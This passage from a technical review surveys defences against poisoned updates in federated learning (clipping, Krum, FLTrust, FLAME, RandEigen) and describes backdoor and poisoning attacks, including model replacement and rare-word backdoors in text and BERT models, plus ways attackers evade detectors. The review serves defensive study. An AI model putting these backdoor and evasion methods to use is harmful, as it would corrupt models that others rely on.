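Norm clipping keeps every update but shortens the long ones. Given a limit C, the server replaces each update x with

x · min(1, C/‖x‖)

and takes the plain average. With C = 1.5, the four honest updates stay as they are, because their lengths are between 1.34 and 1.49. The attacker's update has a length of 9.06, so the server multiplies it by 0.166 and gets about (−1.49, 0.17). The average of all five is then about (0.50, 0.83).

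Clipping has reduced the result's distance from the honest average from 2 units to about 0.5. Each device can now contribute a vector of length at most C/n to the average, here 0.3, in any direction it chooses. Lowering C would restrict the attacker further, but at C = 1 the server would also shorten all four honest updates. The server can clip each update without looking at the rest, which is a practical advantage over the other rules.

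### Bad updates that look honest

All the attacks in these examples are crude. An attacker whose updates stay within the range of honest ones is harder to stop, and Yin and colleagues found that even a few bad values of moderate size can do significant damage.

Some damage from bad devices is unavoidable, whatever rule the server uses. Suppose ten devices each propose a change to a single weight. Eight send 0 and two send 1, and the server is told that two devices are bad but not which. If the two that sent 1 are bad, the honest devices all sent 0, so a sensible rule should return 0. But if two of the devices that sent 0 are bad instead, the honest average is 2/8, or 0.25, and 0 is wrong. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so no rule can reliably return the honest average in both.

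Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, measure a rule's robustness with a coefficient κ. Whatever the updates are, and whichever f of them are bad, the rule must satisfy

(distance from the result to the honest average)² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest updates)

where the variance is the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own average. In the example, the squared error is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, so κ has to be at least a third. The same argument shows that no rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f).

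Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, tightened the known bounds for Krum and derived new ones for Multi-Krum. For 100 devices, ten of them bad, and m = 90 for Multi-Krum, their formulas give these values.

| Rule | Smallest κ that holds in every case |
|---|---|
| Any rule | at least 0.125 |
| Multi-Krum | between 0.5 and 2.6 |
| Krum | between 1.2 and 6.6 |

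The ranges overlap, so they do not prove that Multi-Krum has the better worst case here, although experiments generally favour it. Bareilles and colleagues somewhat overstate their result by describing it as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The *Supplementary proofs* for the AggregaThor training system had established a weaker kind of resilience, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) gave an error bound for a slightly modified version of Multi-Krum. The 2026 work adds explicit bounds on κ.

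### Small errors in millions of weights

The trimmed mean is close to the best possible rule as measured by κ, but κ compares the error with the total variance across all weights, which can be very large in a model with many weights. Suppose honest updates to a model with five million weights vary independently by about 0.1 in each weight. A typical honest update is then at a distance of about 0.1 × √5,000,000 ≈ 224 from the average, but along any single direction the honest updates vary by only about 0.1. If many bad updates are shifted in the same direction, they can move the result much further in that direction than honest variation would, even though each bad update has an ordinary value in every weight.

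A stricter standard compares the error with σ, which now means the spread of the honest updates in the direction where they vary most. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the median and trimmed mean can leave an error of the order of σ·√(ε·d) if a share ε of the devices is bad and nothing else is known about the honest updates. The best possible rules achieve σ·√ε, which is smaller by a factor of √d, or about 2,200 for five million weights.

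Krum has a related problem. It adds up differences over all the weights, so a large error in one weight can give the same total as many small, harmless differences. Bulyan addresses this with two filters. It runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the update chosen each time, until it has selected n − 2f updates. Then, for each weight, it averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median. This needs at least 4f + 3 devices, so the five in the example are too few for even one attacker. With seven devices and one attacker, Bulyan would select five updates and average three values for each weight. A variant in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) uses Multi-Krum for the selection and learns almost as fast as averaging when nearly all the devices are honest.

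*SpectralKrum* (2025) uses the results of earlier rounds to estimate the directions in which honest updates normally vary. It runs Krum on only the part of each update that lies in those directions, and filters out updates with too much of their length outside them. The method depends on the earlier results being mostly clean, so it discards the longest and shortest of them as a precaution.

### Uneven data

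When data differs across devices, honest updates vary more, which makes poisoned updates harder to distinguish from them. Robust rules also discard some honest updates. Suppose five honest devices send updates for one weight. Three send 0, and the other two, which have different data, send 1. The average is 0.4, but the median is 0 and Krum also selects 0, so the two devices that sent 1 have no influence on that weight even though no one is attacking.

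Allouah and colleagues calculated how differences between the honest devices' data affect training. G² is an upper limit on the variance of these devices' gradients when each device uses all its data, so that the gradients differ only because the data does. After T rounds with an aggregation rule of robustness κ, the squared length of the gradient at the chosen model is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/T. The 4κG² term remains however long training runs, unless the devices have identical data, in which case G is zero. Otherwise, no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (f/n)·G².

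One remedy is bucketing, in which the server puts the updates into random groups, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. The averages resemble each other more than single updates do, but one bad device can spoil its whole group. If six of 30 devices are bad and the groups are pairs, up to six of the 15 averages are bad, so the bad share can double from 20% to 40%. In groups of three, it can reach 60%, which gives the attackers a majority. Random grouping usually spoils fewer averages than this, but Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing for its poor worst case and report that it failed against recent attacks in their tests.

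Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, has no random element. The server replaces every update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule:

yᵢ = (sum of the n − f updates closest to xᵢ) / (n − f)

In the example with uneven data, allowing for one bad device, each 0 becomes 0.25, the average of three 0s and a 1, and each 1 becomes 0.5. The median of the five mixed values is 0.25, which is closer to the true average of 0.4 than the original median of 0.

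Mixing also works in the earlier example with an attacker. The four honest updates all become (1, 1), and the attacker's becomes about (−1.5, 1), because its neighbours now include three honest devices. The median of the mixed updates is (1, 1). Their plain average would be only about (0.5, 1), so the robust rule is still needed after mixing.

Allouah and colleagues proved that mixing reduces κ for Krum and the median to the order of f/n, the best achievable, if fewer than half of the devices are bad. Without mixing, the κ of these rules stays around 1 or more even when very few devices are bad. But the server again has to compare every pair of updates, and κ still measures total variance, so the objection about millions of weights still applies.

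### Looking for directions of abnormal variance

Earlier statistical methods kept the error independent of the number of weights but were too slow for neural networks. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri et al., 2025) presents a faster version called RandEigen.

A group of bad updates cannot move the average far without also increasing the variance of the updates. Suppose a tenth of the devices move the average by 1 in some direction. Their updates must be, on average, about 10 units away from the others in that direction, which adds roughly 0.1 × 10², or 10, to the variance there. In general, a share ε of bad devices that moves the average by δ adds variance of about δ²/ε. The server can therefore find the direction in which the updates vary most and remove the ones furthest out.

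RandEigen repeats these steps:

1. Find the direction of greatest variance.
2. Measure how far each update is from the average in that direction.
3. Remove updates at random, with a probability equal to this distance divided by the largest one, so that the furthest update always goes.

The algorithm stops when the greatest variance barely changes from one pass to the next, or when it reaches a limit on the number of passes or removals. It then averages the remaining updates. In the five-device example, the greatest variance is almost exactly along the first weight, where the average is −1. The attacker's update is 8 units from that average and the honest updates are about 2 units from it, so the first pass is certain to remove the attacker's update and has about a one-in-four chance of removing each honest one.

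Earlier filters of this kind had two practical problems. Setting their stopping threshold required knowing in advance how much honest updates vary. RandEigen's stopping test avoids this requirement, although *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025), which uses the method, calls the test a heuristic. The older filters also used a covariance matrix with one row and one column per weight, which would have 25 trillion entries for five million weights.

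RandEigen compresses each update by multiplying it by a random matrix, which approximately preserves the distances between updates. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used, five million numbers become about 1,500, and the covariance matrix shrinks to about 2.4 million entries. The server uses the compressed updates to decide what to remove and the full ones to compute the average. RandEigen's running time is close to proportional to the number of devices times the number of weights, but the compression alone takes about 1,500 multiplications for every number in the updates. With 100 devices, RandEigen therefore needs more arithmetic than Krum's pairwise comparisons, and it runs faster than Krum only with thousands of devices.

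Lee and colleagues proved that, if at most one device in twelve is bad, the expected distance between the result and the honest average is at most

√20 · (2/ε + 2) · σ

where σ is again the honest spread in the direction where it is greatest. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. The multiplier is large, however: about 116 when a twelfth of the devices are bad, and about 900 when only 1% are. A smaller attack should be easier to resist, so the growth probably reflects a loose proof. But it means that the guarantee is near-optimal only in its independence from the number of weights. For a small network of 262,144 weights, √d is 512, and the proven multiplier at 1% is larger than that. Uneven data would also weaken the guarantee, because it increases σ.

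The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Lee and colleagues simulated 100 devices training a network of roughly that size to recognise handwritten digits. Twenty of the devices were bad, a larger share than the proof covers. The table compares RandEigen with plain averaging and with an older filter that saves time by processing the weights in groups of 1,000.

| Attack | Measure | Averaging | Older filter | RandEigen |
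|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | accuracy | 94.5% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| HiDRA (untargeted) | accuracy | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Another untargeted attack | accuracy | 14.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| A backdoor | attack success | 19.5% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Targeted misclassification | attack success | 100% | 30% | 10% |

An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten digits. Without an attack, the older filter took about 38 seconds per round, RandEigen took 2.5 seconds, and plain averaging took less than a hundredth of a second. RandEigen still worked when up to a third of the devices were bad, but not when more were.

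Results were similar when twenty devices trained BERT, a language model with about 134 million weights, to classify the sentiment of sentences. Under the HiDRA attack, accuracy was 92.7% with RandEigen and 44.8% with averaging. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, from 94.5% with averaging to 92.5%. The reported time of 1.6 seconds per round is puzzling, because the digit experiment took longer, yet training BERT would require the devices to send about a hundred times as many numbers in total. They may have updated only part of the model.

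The results against HiDRA are the most striking, but they do not show how RandEigen would fare against an attack designed to defeat it. Kolluri and another member of the team had helped develop HiDRA in 2024 to exploit the fixed thresholds of older filters, and the version the team tested still targeted those thresholds. Lee and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could succeed by shifting the average only slightly in each round, which a limit on the error per round would not prevent.

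## Scoring each device's update to find the poisoned ones

An anomaly detector scores each update, and the server uses the scores to exclude or down-weight suspicious ones. The median, Krum and similar rules compare updates only with one another, so they fail once bad devices outnumber honest ones, and sometimes well before that. A detector can also use other evidence, such as clean data on the server or a device's past behaviour. The detector normally has to read every update unencrypted, although some cryptographic methods can compute similarity on encrypted updates.

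### A reference from clean data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train alongside the devices. Its operator first collects a small dataset that nobody has tampered with, typically of 100 examples. In every round the server trains the current model on this data as a device would, which gives it a reference update g₀. It then computes the cosine similarity between g₀ and each device's update gᵢ, a number from −1 to 1 that says how nearly the two point the same way:

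cᵢ = (gᵢ · g₀) / (‖gᵢ‖·‖g₀‖)

The device's trust score tᵢ is cᵢ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Finally, the server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes an average weighted by trust:

result = Σ tᵢ·(‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖)·gᵢ / Σ tᵢ

In the running five-device example, suppose the reference is (1, 1).

| Device | Update | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
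| 1 | (1.0, 0.9) | 0.999 | 0.999 | (1.05, 0.95) |
| 2 | (1.1, 1.0) | 0.999 | 0.999 | (1.05, 0.95) |
| 3 | (0.9, 1.1) | 0.995 | 0.995 | (0.90, 1.09) |
| 4 | (1.0, 1.0) | 1.000 | 1.000 | (1.00, 1.00) |
| 5 | (−9, 1) | −0.62 | 0 | no weight |

The result is about (1, 1). The server leaves the reference out of the average because 100 examples make a poor training set. On handwritten digits, a model trained only on the server's clean data had an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

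To get any weight, a bad device has to send an update that points partly in the reference direction. If the update is at an angle θ to the reference, its trust score is cos θ, and its weighted push perpendicular to the reference is cos θ · sin θ times the reference's length, which is at most half that length. If all honest updates matched the reference exactly, 20 bad devices out of 100 could turn the result by at most about 6 degrees, and 60 by at most about 25. Real updates match the reference less closely, so attackers can turn the result further.

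Cao and colleagues simulated 100 devices training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Twenty of the devices were malicious, and the attackers knew everything about the training, including the honest updates. The first three rows show the model's error rate, and the last row shows how often the backdoor worked.

| | Averaging | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
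| No attack | 16% | 24% | 25% | 54% | 18% |
| Attack designed for the trimmed mean and median | 81% | 72% | 75% | 51% | 20% |
| Attack designed for FLTrust | 90% | 69% | 82% | 58% | 20% |
| Backdoor success | 100% | 96% | 96% | 7% | 2% |

FLTrust withstood the attack designed for it with 40% to 60% of the devices malicious, depending on the dataset. Rules that rely on an honest majority cannot guarantee that. A proof also bounds FLTrust's error for any number of malicious devices, but it assumes that the error surface is bowl-shaped and that all the data, including the server's, comes from the same source. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the ratio of weights to clean examples, so it is loose for a large network and 100 clean examples.

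### Honest devices that score zero

Suppose a sixth device is honest but has unusual data, and sends (−1.0, 0.8). This update's cosine similarity to the reference is −0.2/(1.28 × 1.41), or about −0.11, so FLTrust gives it no weight, just like the attacker's update. The average of the five honest updates would be (0.6, 0.96), but FLTrust still returns about (1, 1).

This kind of false alarm mostly harms the device's owner. The device uses power and bandwidth to train an update that the server throws away, and the model learns nothing from its data, so the model will probably work less well for that owner and for people like them. The operator may never notice, because overall accuracy hardly changes when the excluded group is small. Cao and colleagues measured error rates over the whole test set, which do not show how many honest devices scored zero.

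False alarms also tend to affect the same devices repeatedly. A detector that excludes 3% of honest devices because of their data may exclude the same 3% every round, whereas if it chose them at random, every device would still contribute to most rounds. The two medical devices in the earlier sensor study would be obvious candidates for repeated exclusion.

A bad reference can ruin the model for every device. Cao and colleagues tested this by filling part of the clean dataset with examples from a single class. The error rates on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

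| Share of clean data from one class | No attack | Attack designed for FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

When 80% of the clean data came from one class, the model did no better than guessing, even without an attack. Moderate imbalance did little harm unless an attacker exploited it.

These tests changed only the proportions of the classes. A real clean dataset might lack a whole language or type of sensor. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google collecting a clean dataset from employees typing on Gboard, but a company's staff are unlikely to type like all its users. They also acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if an insider poisons the clean dataset.

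### Clustering, then noise

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, do without clean data and assume that more than half of the devices are honest. Their server does three things each round:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of uploaded models, looks for one dense cluster that contains more than half of them, and rejects the rest.
2. It clips the remaining updates to the median length of all the updates.
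3. It averages them and adds random noise to every weight, in proportion to that median length.

The cluster has no fixed width, so the server does not need to know how many devices are malicious or how many backdoors they are trying to plant. An attacker can get into the cluster by imitating honest updates, but this weakens the backdoor, and the noise is meant to erase what remains. In a test with 40 malicious devices out of 100, removing the backdoor with noise alone took a standard deviation of 0.10, which cut the model's accuracy to 54%. After clustering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 100%.

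That test trained a model to spot malware in traffic from smart-home devices. In another experiment on the same data, again with 40 bad devices out of 100, Nguyen and colleagues split up to eight backdoors among the attackers. No poisoned update got through, and 95.2% of the rejected updates were poisoned. This implies 42 rejections, including updates from two of the 60 honest devices, for a detection rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of about 3%.

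Honest devices fared worse when the model learned to predict words from the posts of Reddit users, whose data is naturally uneven. FLAME again let no poisoned update through, but only 22.2% of the updates it rejected were poisoned, and the rest were honest. The paper calls this figure a "true positive rate", but its formula gives the share of rejections that were correct. So many honest updates can be rejected because the clustering rule can discard almost half of the updates in any round, however few attackers there are. Overall accuracy was only slightly lower, at 22.3% compared with 22.7% without an attack or a defence.

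Nguyen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own filter. They made 80 of 200 devices malicious and gave them varying small amounts of poisoned data, so that the poisoned updates filled the gap between the honest cluster and the obvious outliers. The filter rejected only honest updates, and two thirds of the updates it accepted were poisoned. The backdoor worked every time when the filter was the only defense, but never worked when clipping and noise were added.

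The noise matters a great deal, but the case for it rests on the experiments because the theory behind it is weak. FLAME justifies the noise by differential privacy, which limits how much changing one record can alter the probability of any result. The limit is essentially a factor of e^ε, and privacy researchers usually want ε to be small. Its ε values range from 395 to 4,191 in FLAME, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

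### Comparing a device with its past

*FLDetector* (2022) uses a different signal, the consistency of each device from one round to the next. An honest device's gradient changes in a fairly predictable way as the shared model moves, so the server can estimate what the device should send:

predicted gradient = previous gradient + H · (current weights − previous weights)

H is an estimate of the curvature, which is how fast gradients change as the weights change. The server derives it from recent rounds. A device's suspicion score is the distance between its predicted update and the one it actually sends, averaged over several rounds. If the scores fall into clearly separate groups, the server removes the devices in the higher-scoring group.

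For example, suppose a device's error is (w − 10)², so its gradient is 2(w − 10) and the curvature is 2. At w = 0 the gradient is −20. When the model moves to w = 3, the server predicts a gradient of −20 + 2 × 3 = −14, which is what an honest device will send. An attacker who picks the most damaging update in each round has no particular reason to match the prediction.

*FLDetector* targets attacks by many devices, which robust rules cannot withstand, and it does not assume that the higher-scoring group is the smaller one. But it uses one curvature estimate for every device, and uneven data can make that estimate wrong. In the earlier example of two honest devices with errors w² and 9(w − 10)², the curvatures are 2 and 18, so an estimate of 10 would mispredict both devices' updates.

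The method also needs devices that return round after round. A fixed group of roadside sensors would do this, but most phones do not. Han, Jin and colleagues (2023) add in *Kick Bad Guys Out!* that an attack may come before the server has enough history. The code they examined started checking at round 50 on two image datasets and at round 20 on another.

### One-class classifiers

A one-class classifier learns what normal examples look like and flags anything else. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) applies one to the internal behaviour of each device's model. The method needs a clean public dataset that covers every class.

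The server first trains a reference model on part of this dataset and records the activations, or outputs, of its last hidden layer. A one-class support vector machine learns the normal range of these records, which also include the input and the model's confidence in its answer. When a device uploads its weights, the server runs the device's model on the rest of the public data and counts how many of the resulting records the classifier flags. It rejects the update if the share is above a limit:

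limit = share flagged for the reference model on test data + its difference from the share on training data

For a model that classified heartbeats, these numbers were 15% and 10%, so the limit was 25%. Raza and colleagues tried eight kinds of attack on the heartbeat model and eight on a model that recognised activities such as walking and typing. They caught the bad device all 16 times and raised no false alarms on the 32 honest updates, but one honest heartbeat device reached 22.1%, close to the limit.

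The simulation had only three devices, one of them malicious, and the honest ones differed mainly in having 40% to 50% fewer examples of one class, so it provides little evidence for the claim that the method works with any number of attackers. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the method would struggle with rare diseases and other data missing from the public set, and that many devices could evade detection by working together, each adding too little poison to cross the limit. A server without suitable public data could generate its own, as in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), which compares the losses of uploaded models on a synthetic dataset.

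### Isolation forests for connected sensors

Anley, Genovese and colleagues (2025), in *FLIFRA*, move part of the detection onto the devices. Before training, each device checks its own records with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that split the data at random. An unusual record ends up alone after only a few splits. If it takes h splits on average, and c is the typical number for a dataset of that size, its anomaly score is

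score = 2^(−h/c)

A typical record scores 0.5, and one isolated in a quarter of the usual number of splits scores 0.84. The device discards the highest-scoring records and trains on the rest.

The server then keeps a reputation for each device, based on how far its updates are from the coordinate-wise median. If dᵢ is device i's distance and α is a number between 0 and 1,

new reputation = α · old reputation + (1 − α) · (1 − dᵢ / largest distance)

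A device whose reputation falls below a threshold gets no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their reputations. The median is a safe reference only if most devices are honest.

Anley and colleagues tested this on three network traffic datasets, with at least 100 devices per round and 10% to 40% of them bad. The share of records to discard determined the detection rate.

| Share of records discarded | Detection rate | False alarms |
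|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 85% | under 1% |
| 2% | over 90% | under 1.5% |
| 5% | over 95% | under 3% |

It is unclear whether these rates count records or devices. The algorithm discards the same share of a device's records whether or not anyone has poisoned them. A system learning to recognise intrusions may need some of the rarest records.

The isolation forest also runs on a machine that the attacker may control. It can help when someone feeds false readings to a sensor whose software is intact, but an attacker who has taken over the software can skip it. That leaves only the reputation score, which an attacker can raise by having an accomplice send a more extreme update. A poisoned update 2 units from the median scores 0 for the round if it is the furthest away, but 0.8 if an accomplice sends one 10 units away.

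Even so, the reputations and the isolation forest both helped in the tests. With 40% bad devices on traffic from connected household equipment, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82.7% with plain averaging, 89.4% with reputations alone and 92.9% with both. Anley and colleagues argue that faster convergence makes up for the extra computation, but training still took longer: 88 minutes (about 40 rounds of 2.2 minutes), compared with 60 minutes (50 rounds of 1.2 minutes) for plain averaging.

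### Checking only when a round looks abnormal

When few devices are malicious, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can exclude mostly honest ones. For example, if 10 of 10,000 devices are malicious, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly excludes 3% of honest devices will exclude nine or ten malicious devices and about 300 honest ones.

Han and colleagues therefore use the plain average unless they detect something suspicious. Their server first compares each uploaded model with the previous shared model and with the same device's previous upload. If any cosine similarity is below a limit, usually 0.5, the server runs a second check. The first check doesn't exclude any devices, so a device with unusual data normally keeps its full weight.

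This trigger is coarse because it compares whole models instead of updates. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. If the shared model in the running example were (10, 10), the attacker's update of (−9, 1) would produce the model (1, 11), whose similarity to the shared model is 0.77, so the attack would not trigger the second check. Han and colleagues still found that the trigger was correct in at least 93% of rounds in tests with ten devices, four of them malicious.

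The second check measures each model's distance from the previous round's average model. The server excludes a device if

distance > mean distance + λ · standard deviation

The method is inspired by the three-sigma rule, under which λ would be 3, but the experiments mostly use 0.5 because attackers increase both the mean and the standard deviation of the distances. For example, if six honest models are at a distance of 1 and four bad ones at 10, the mean is 4.6 and the standard deviation is 4.4. The limit is then 6.8 with λ = 0.5, which excludes all four attackers, but 17.8 with λ = 3, which excludes none. The low setting is risky after a false trigger, because if there are no attackers and the distances follow a normal distribution, about 31% of honest devices will be above the limit.

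In a test of 100 rounds, four of the ten devices were malicious and sent random weights every round. With λ = 0.5, the second check caught all 400 bad uploads and excluded no honest ones, but random weights are easy to detect. Han and colleagues also ran the system on 20 real edge devices, five of them malicious. Ten rounds of training a simple digit classifier took 221 seconds. The method assumes that at least half of the devices are honest.

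Devices may also suspect the server of excluding them arbitrarily. The server therefore publishes a zero-knowledge proof that it ran both checks correctly, which reveals nothing about anyone's model. Producing the proof took 33 seconds per round for a small image network and 100 seconds for a larger one, and a device could verify it in 3 milliseconds. To limit the computation, the checks cover only the network's second-to-last layer, which in the smaller network held 7,936 of about 1.2 million weights. The proof shows only that the server ran the checks correctly, so an honest device excluded for its unusual data would still receive a valid proof.

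### Attackers who know the detector

Han and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the defence. An adaptive attacker could leave the second-to-last layer almost unchanged and poison the others. Han and colleagues suggest varying the layer the defence checks, but they did not test this. Raza and colleagues allow for attackers who know the whole detector in their threat model, but they used only standard attacks in their experiments.

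More recent tests have not resolved the question. In 2025, Anley and colleagues varied the number of poisoned devices but did not design an attack against their own reputation score. The RandEigen tests of the same year had a similar limitation.

The attacks on FLTrust and FLAME by their own designers are better evidence, although Cao and colleagues concede that stronger attacks on FLTrust may exist. Both defences held because they limited what an accepted update could do. FLTrust rescaled updates, while FLAME, whose detector had failed completely, clipped them and added noise. An attacker who knows the rules can often get an update accepted, and the damage then depends on how harmful an ordinary-looking update can be.

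## How much damage poisoned updates do at realistic scale

Much of the worry about poisoned updates goes back to an experiment in which eight devices out of about 83,000 planted a backdoor in a word-prediction model. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, called their method model replacement. The attacker takes the shared model G and trains a copy X that does its normal job but also contains the backdoor. The attacker's device then uploads the difference, multiplied by a factor γ:

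upload = γ · (X − G)

If the server's averaging divides each upload by γ, the shared model moves from G to X. Honest updates add some error, but late in training they largely cancel each other out. In the experiments, γ was 100.

The text model was trained on posts from 83,293 Reddit users, each representing one device, and the server picked 100 of them per round. The backdoor made the model finish a particular sentence with the attacker's chosen word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". A single upload immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% and left normal accuracy unchanged. The backdoors then faded, but even one of the weaker ones worked for more than 20 further rounds.

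In a longer test, an attacker with 0.01% of the devices, or about eight, reached an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The server would pick one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds, so the result depends on one upload having a lasting effect. Attackers who could only tamper with training data needed many more devices for a similar effect. The paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of the devices, or about 2,100, in another.

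The server in these runs had no defence, and the attacker's upload was a hundred times longer than the change it was meant to produce. Bagdasaryan and colleagues then tested norm clipping combined with added noise, using 1,000 devices per round. When they varied the noise, they set the length limit at 15, but five of their ten backdoor sentences needed longer updates. The attack still worked if the attacker had at least 5% of the devices in the round, though better for some sentences than for others. Tighter limits stopped the attack but made the model worse at its normal task. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practical systems.

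### Loss of accuracy at production rates

Most research on untargeted poisoning assumes that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of the devices. For Google's keyboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) studied poisoning with shares of compromised devices they considered practical, and concluded that production systems are highly robust.

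They argued that only two kinds of attacker matter in practice. One corrupts the data on some devices before training starts and never sees the model. Because this takes little access, the attacker might reach 0.1% of devices. The other breaks into the devices, reads the current model and writes a new poisoned update in every round. This is harder, so they put the limit at 0.01% of devices.

The team simulated three tasks, spreading FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) over 34,000 devices, CIFAR-10 over 1,000, and Purchase (shopping records) over 5,000. The server picked 25 or 50 devices per round for 500 or 1,000 rounds. The table shows the model's accuracy under plain averaging.

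| Dataset | No attack | Tampered data, 0.1% of devices | Tampered updates, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. Its results section gives different losses for FEMNIST, about two points for tampered updates and five for tampered data.

Losing ten percentage points of accuracy is a lot for a system described as highly robust. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves write that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter commercially, and that the operator might never notice it because there would be no benchmark to compare against.

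The reported accuracy is the best the model reached in any round, which also makes plain averaging look better than it is. An attacker who can write any update multiplies it by an enormous number, such as 10²⁰, and the model learns nothing more once the server has averaged that in. The last column therefore mostly shows how far training had got before an attacker was first selected. On FEMNIST, 500 rounds of 50 devices make 25,000 selections. At 0.01%, attackers can expect 2.5 of them, and the chance that they get none is about 8%. An operator who kept only the final model would usually have a useless one, but one who tested every version could go back to the last good model. An update of that size is also easy to notice.

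Plain averaging held up as well as it did because most rounds contained no attacker, but larger rounds are more likely to include one. If 0.01% of devices are compromised, a round of 50 has about a 0.5% chance of including an attacker, while a round of 5,000, the top of the usual range for phones, has about a 39% chance. The team found that picking more devices per round made this particular attack stronger.

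The evidence for simple defences is much stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, having 1% of devices compromised lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, whether the attackers tampered with data or updates. For tampered updates, 1% is a hundred times the share of compromised devices that the team considered practical. Clipping did about as well as the other two rules and takes hardly more computation than averaging. It limits the length of each update, so if 1% of devices push in the same direction with updates at that limit, they move the average by only 1% of the limit.

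The effects of small poisoned updates can still add up over many rounds. In a run of 5,000 rounds where 0.1% of devices were malicious, accuracy fell by up to five points with clipping but did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean.

Attackers who could only corrupt training data relied on large amounts of it. On FEMNIST, each malicious device trained on 20,000 false examples, while an honest one had about 20. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, data poisoning by up to 1% of devices had a negligible effect when each malicious device held no more than 1,000 times the average amount of data, even under plain averaging. Capping how much data each device may use is therefore a low-overhead defence, provided the attacker has not replaced the software that enforces the cap.

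How reassuring these results are for an operator depends on whether 0.01% is the right rate. That figure comes from earlier surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised phones. If a billion phones take part, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 each, buying them would cost $2.5 million, plus the wages of people who keep the attack working as the app changes. That is a lot to spend on making a keyboard slightly worse, but a government or a large company could afford it. The estimate also assumes that the operator keeps out fake devices, which would be far cheaper than real ones.

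Two of the study's four authors worked at Google, which runs one of the largest federated learning systems. That probably explains why the study reflects production systems better than most academic work does, but it is also a reason to want independent tests. The study covers untargeted attacks and leaves out backdoors, the kind of attack that first raised concern. Shejwalkar and colleagues noted that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor even against advanced defences.

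### What norm clipping does to backdoors

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) had already tested clipping against model replacement. The experiment used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 devices per round, and the attacker wanted the model to read 7s written by 30 particular people as 1s. The attacker knew the limit on update length and trained a backdoored model whose update stayed within it.

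In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. With one attacker in every round, equivalent to 3.3% of all devices, limiting updates to a length of 3 stopped the backdoor and barely affected normal accuracy. A limit of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding a little random noise weakened the attack. Even without a defence, the attack was less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of the devices.

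An important difference from the 2018 experiment is that Sun and colleagues let honest devices hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, so honest training kept repairing the damage. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' image experiments, only the attacker had pictures with the backdoor feature, such as green cars, which the model learned to classify as birds.

An attacker can plant a backdoor for rare inputs that hardly any honest device holds. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) developed such backdoors and found them strongest when no honest device had similar examples. The Krum defense made the attack stronger in some cases, because it could discard honest updates and accept the poisoned one.

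Text offers many rare inputs. In the Reddit model, 94% of the weights belonged to individual words, and a device changed only the weights of words that appeared in its own data. If a trigger contains a rare word, honest devices seldom change the weights that hold the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) exploited this by poisoning only the weights of rare words. Clipping, with a limit chosen to preserve normal accuracy, disrupted the backdoor during training but barely changed its final success rate.

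*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a similar contrast between images and text. Clipping cut a backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 images from 90% to 26% without reducing accuracy. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still succeeded 60% to 70% of the time. Adding noise lowered the success rates of two of them from about 61% to about 56%.

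Clipping therefore works well against a device that tries to replace the model in one round, but much less well against a backdoor that honest data never contradicts. It also requires the server to measure each update's length, or to have some proof that a hidden update is short enough.

### A test with random selection and unreliable devices

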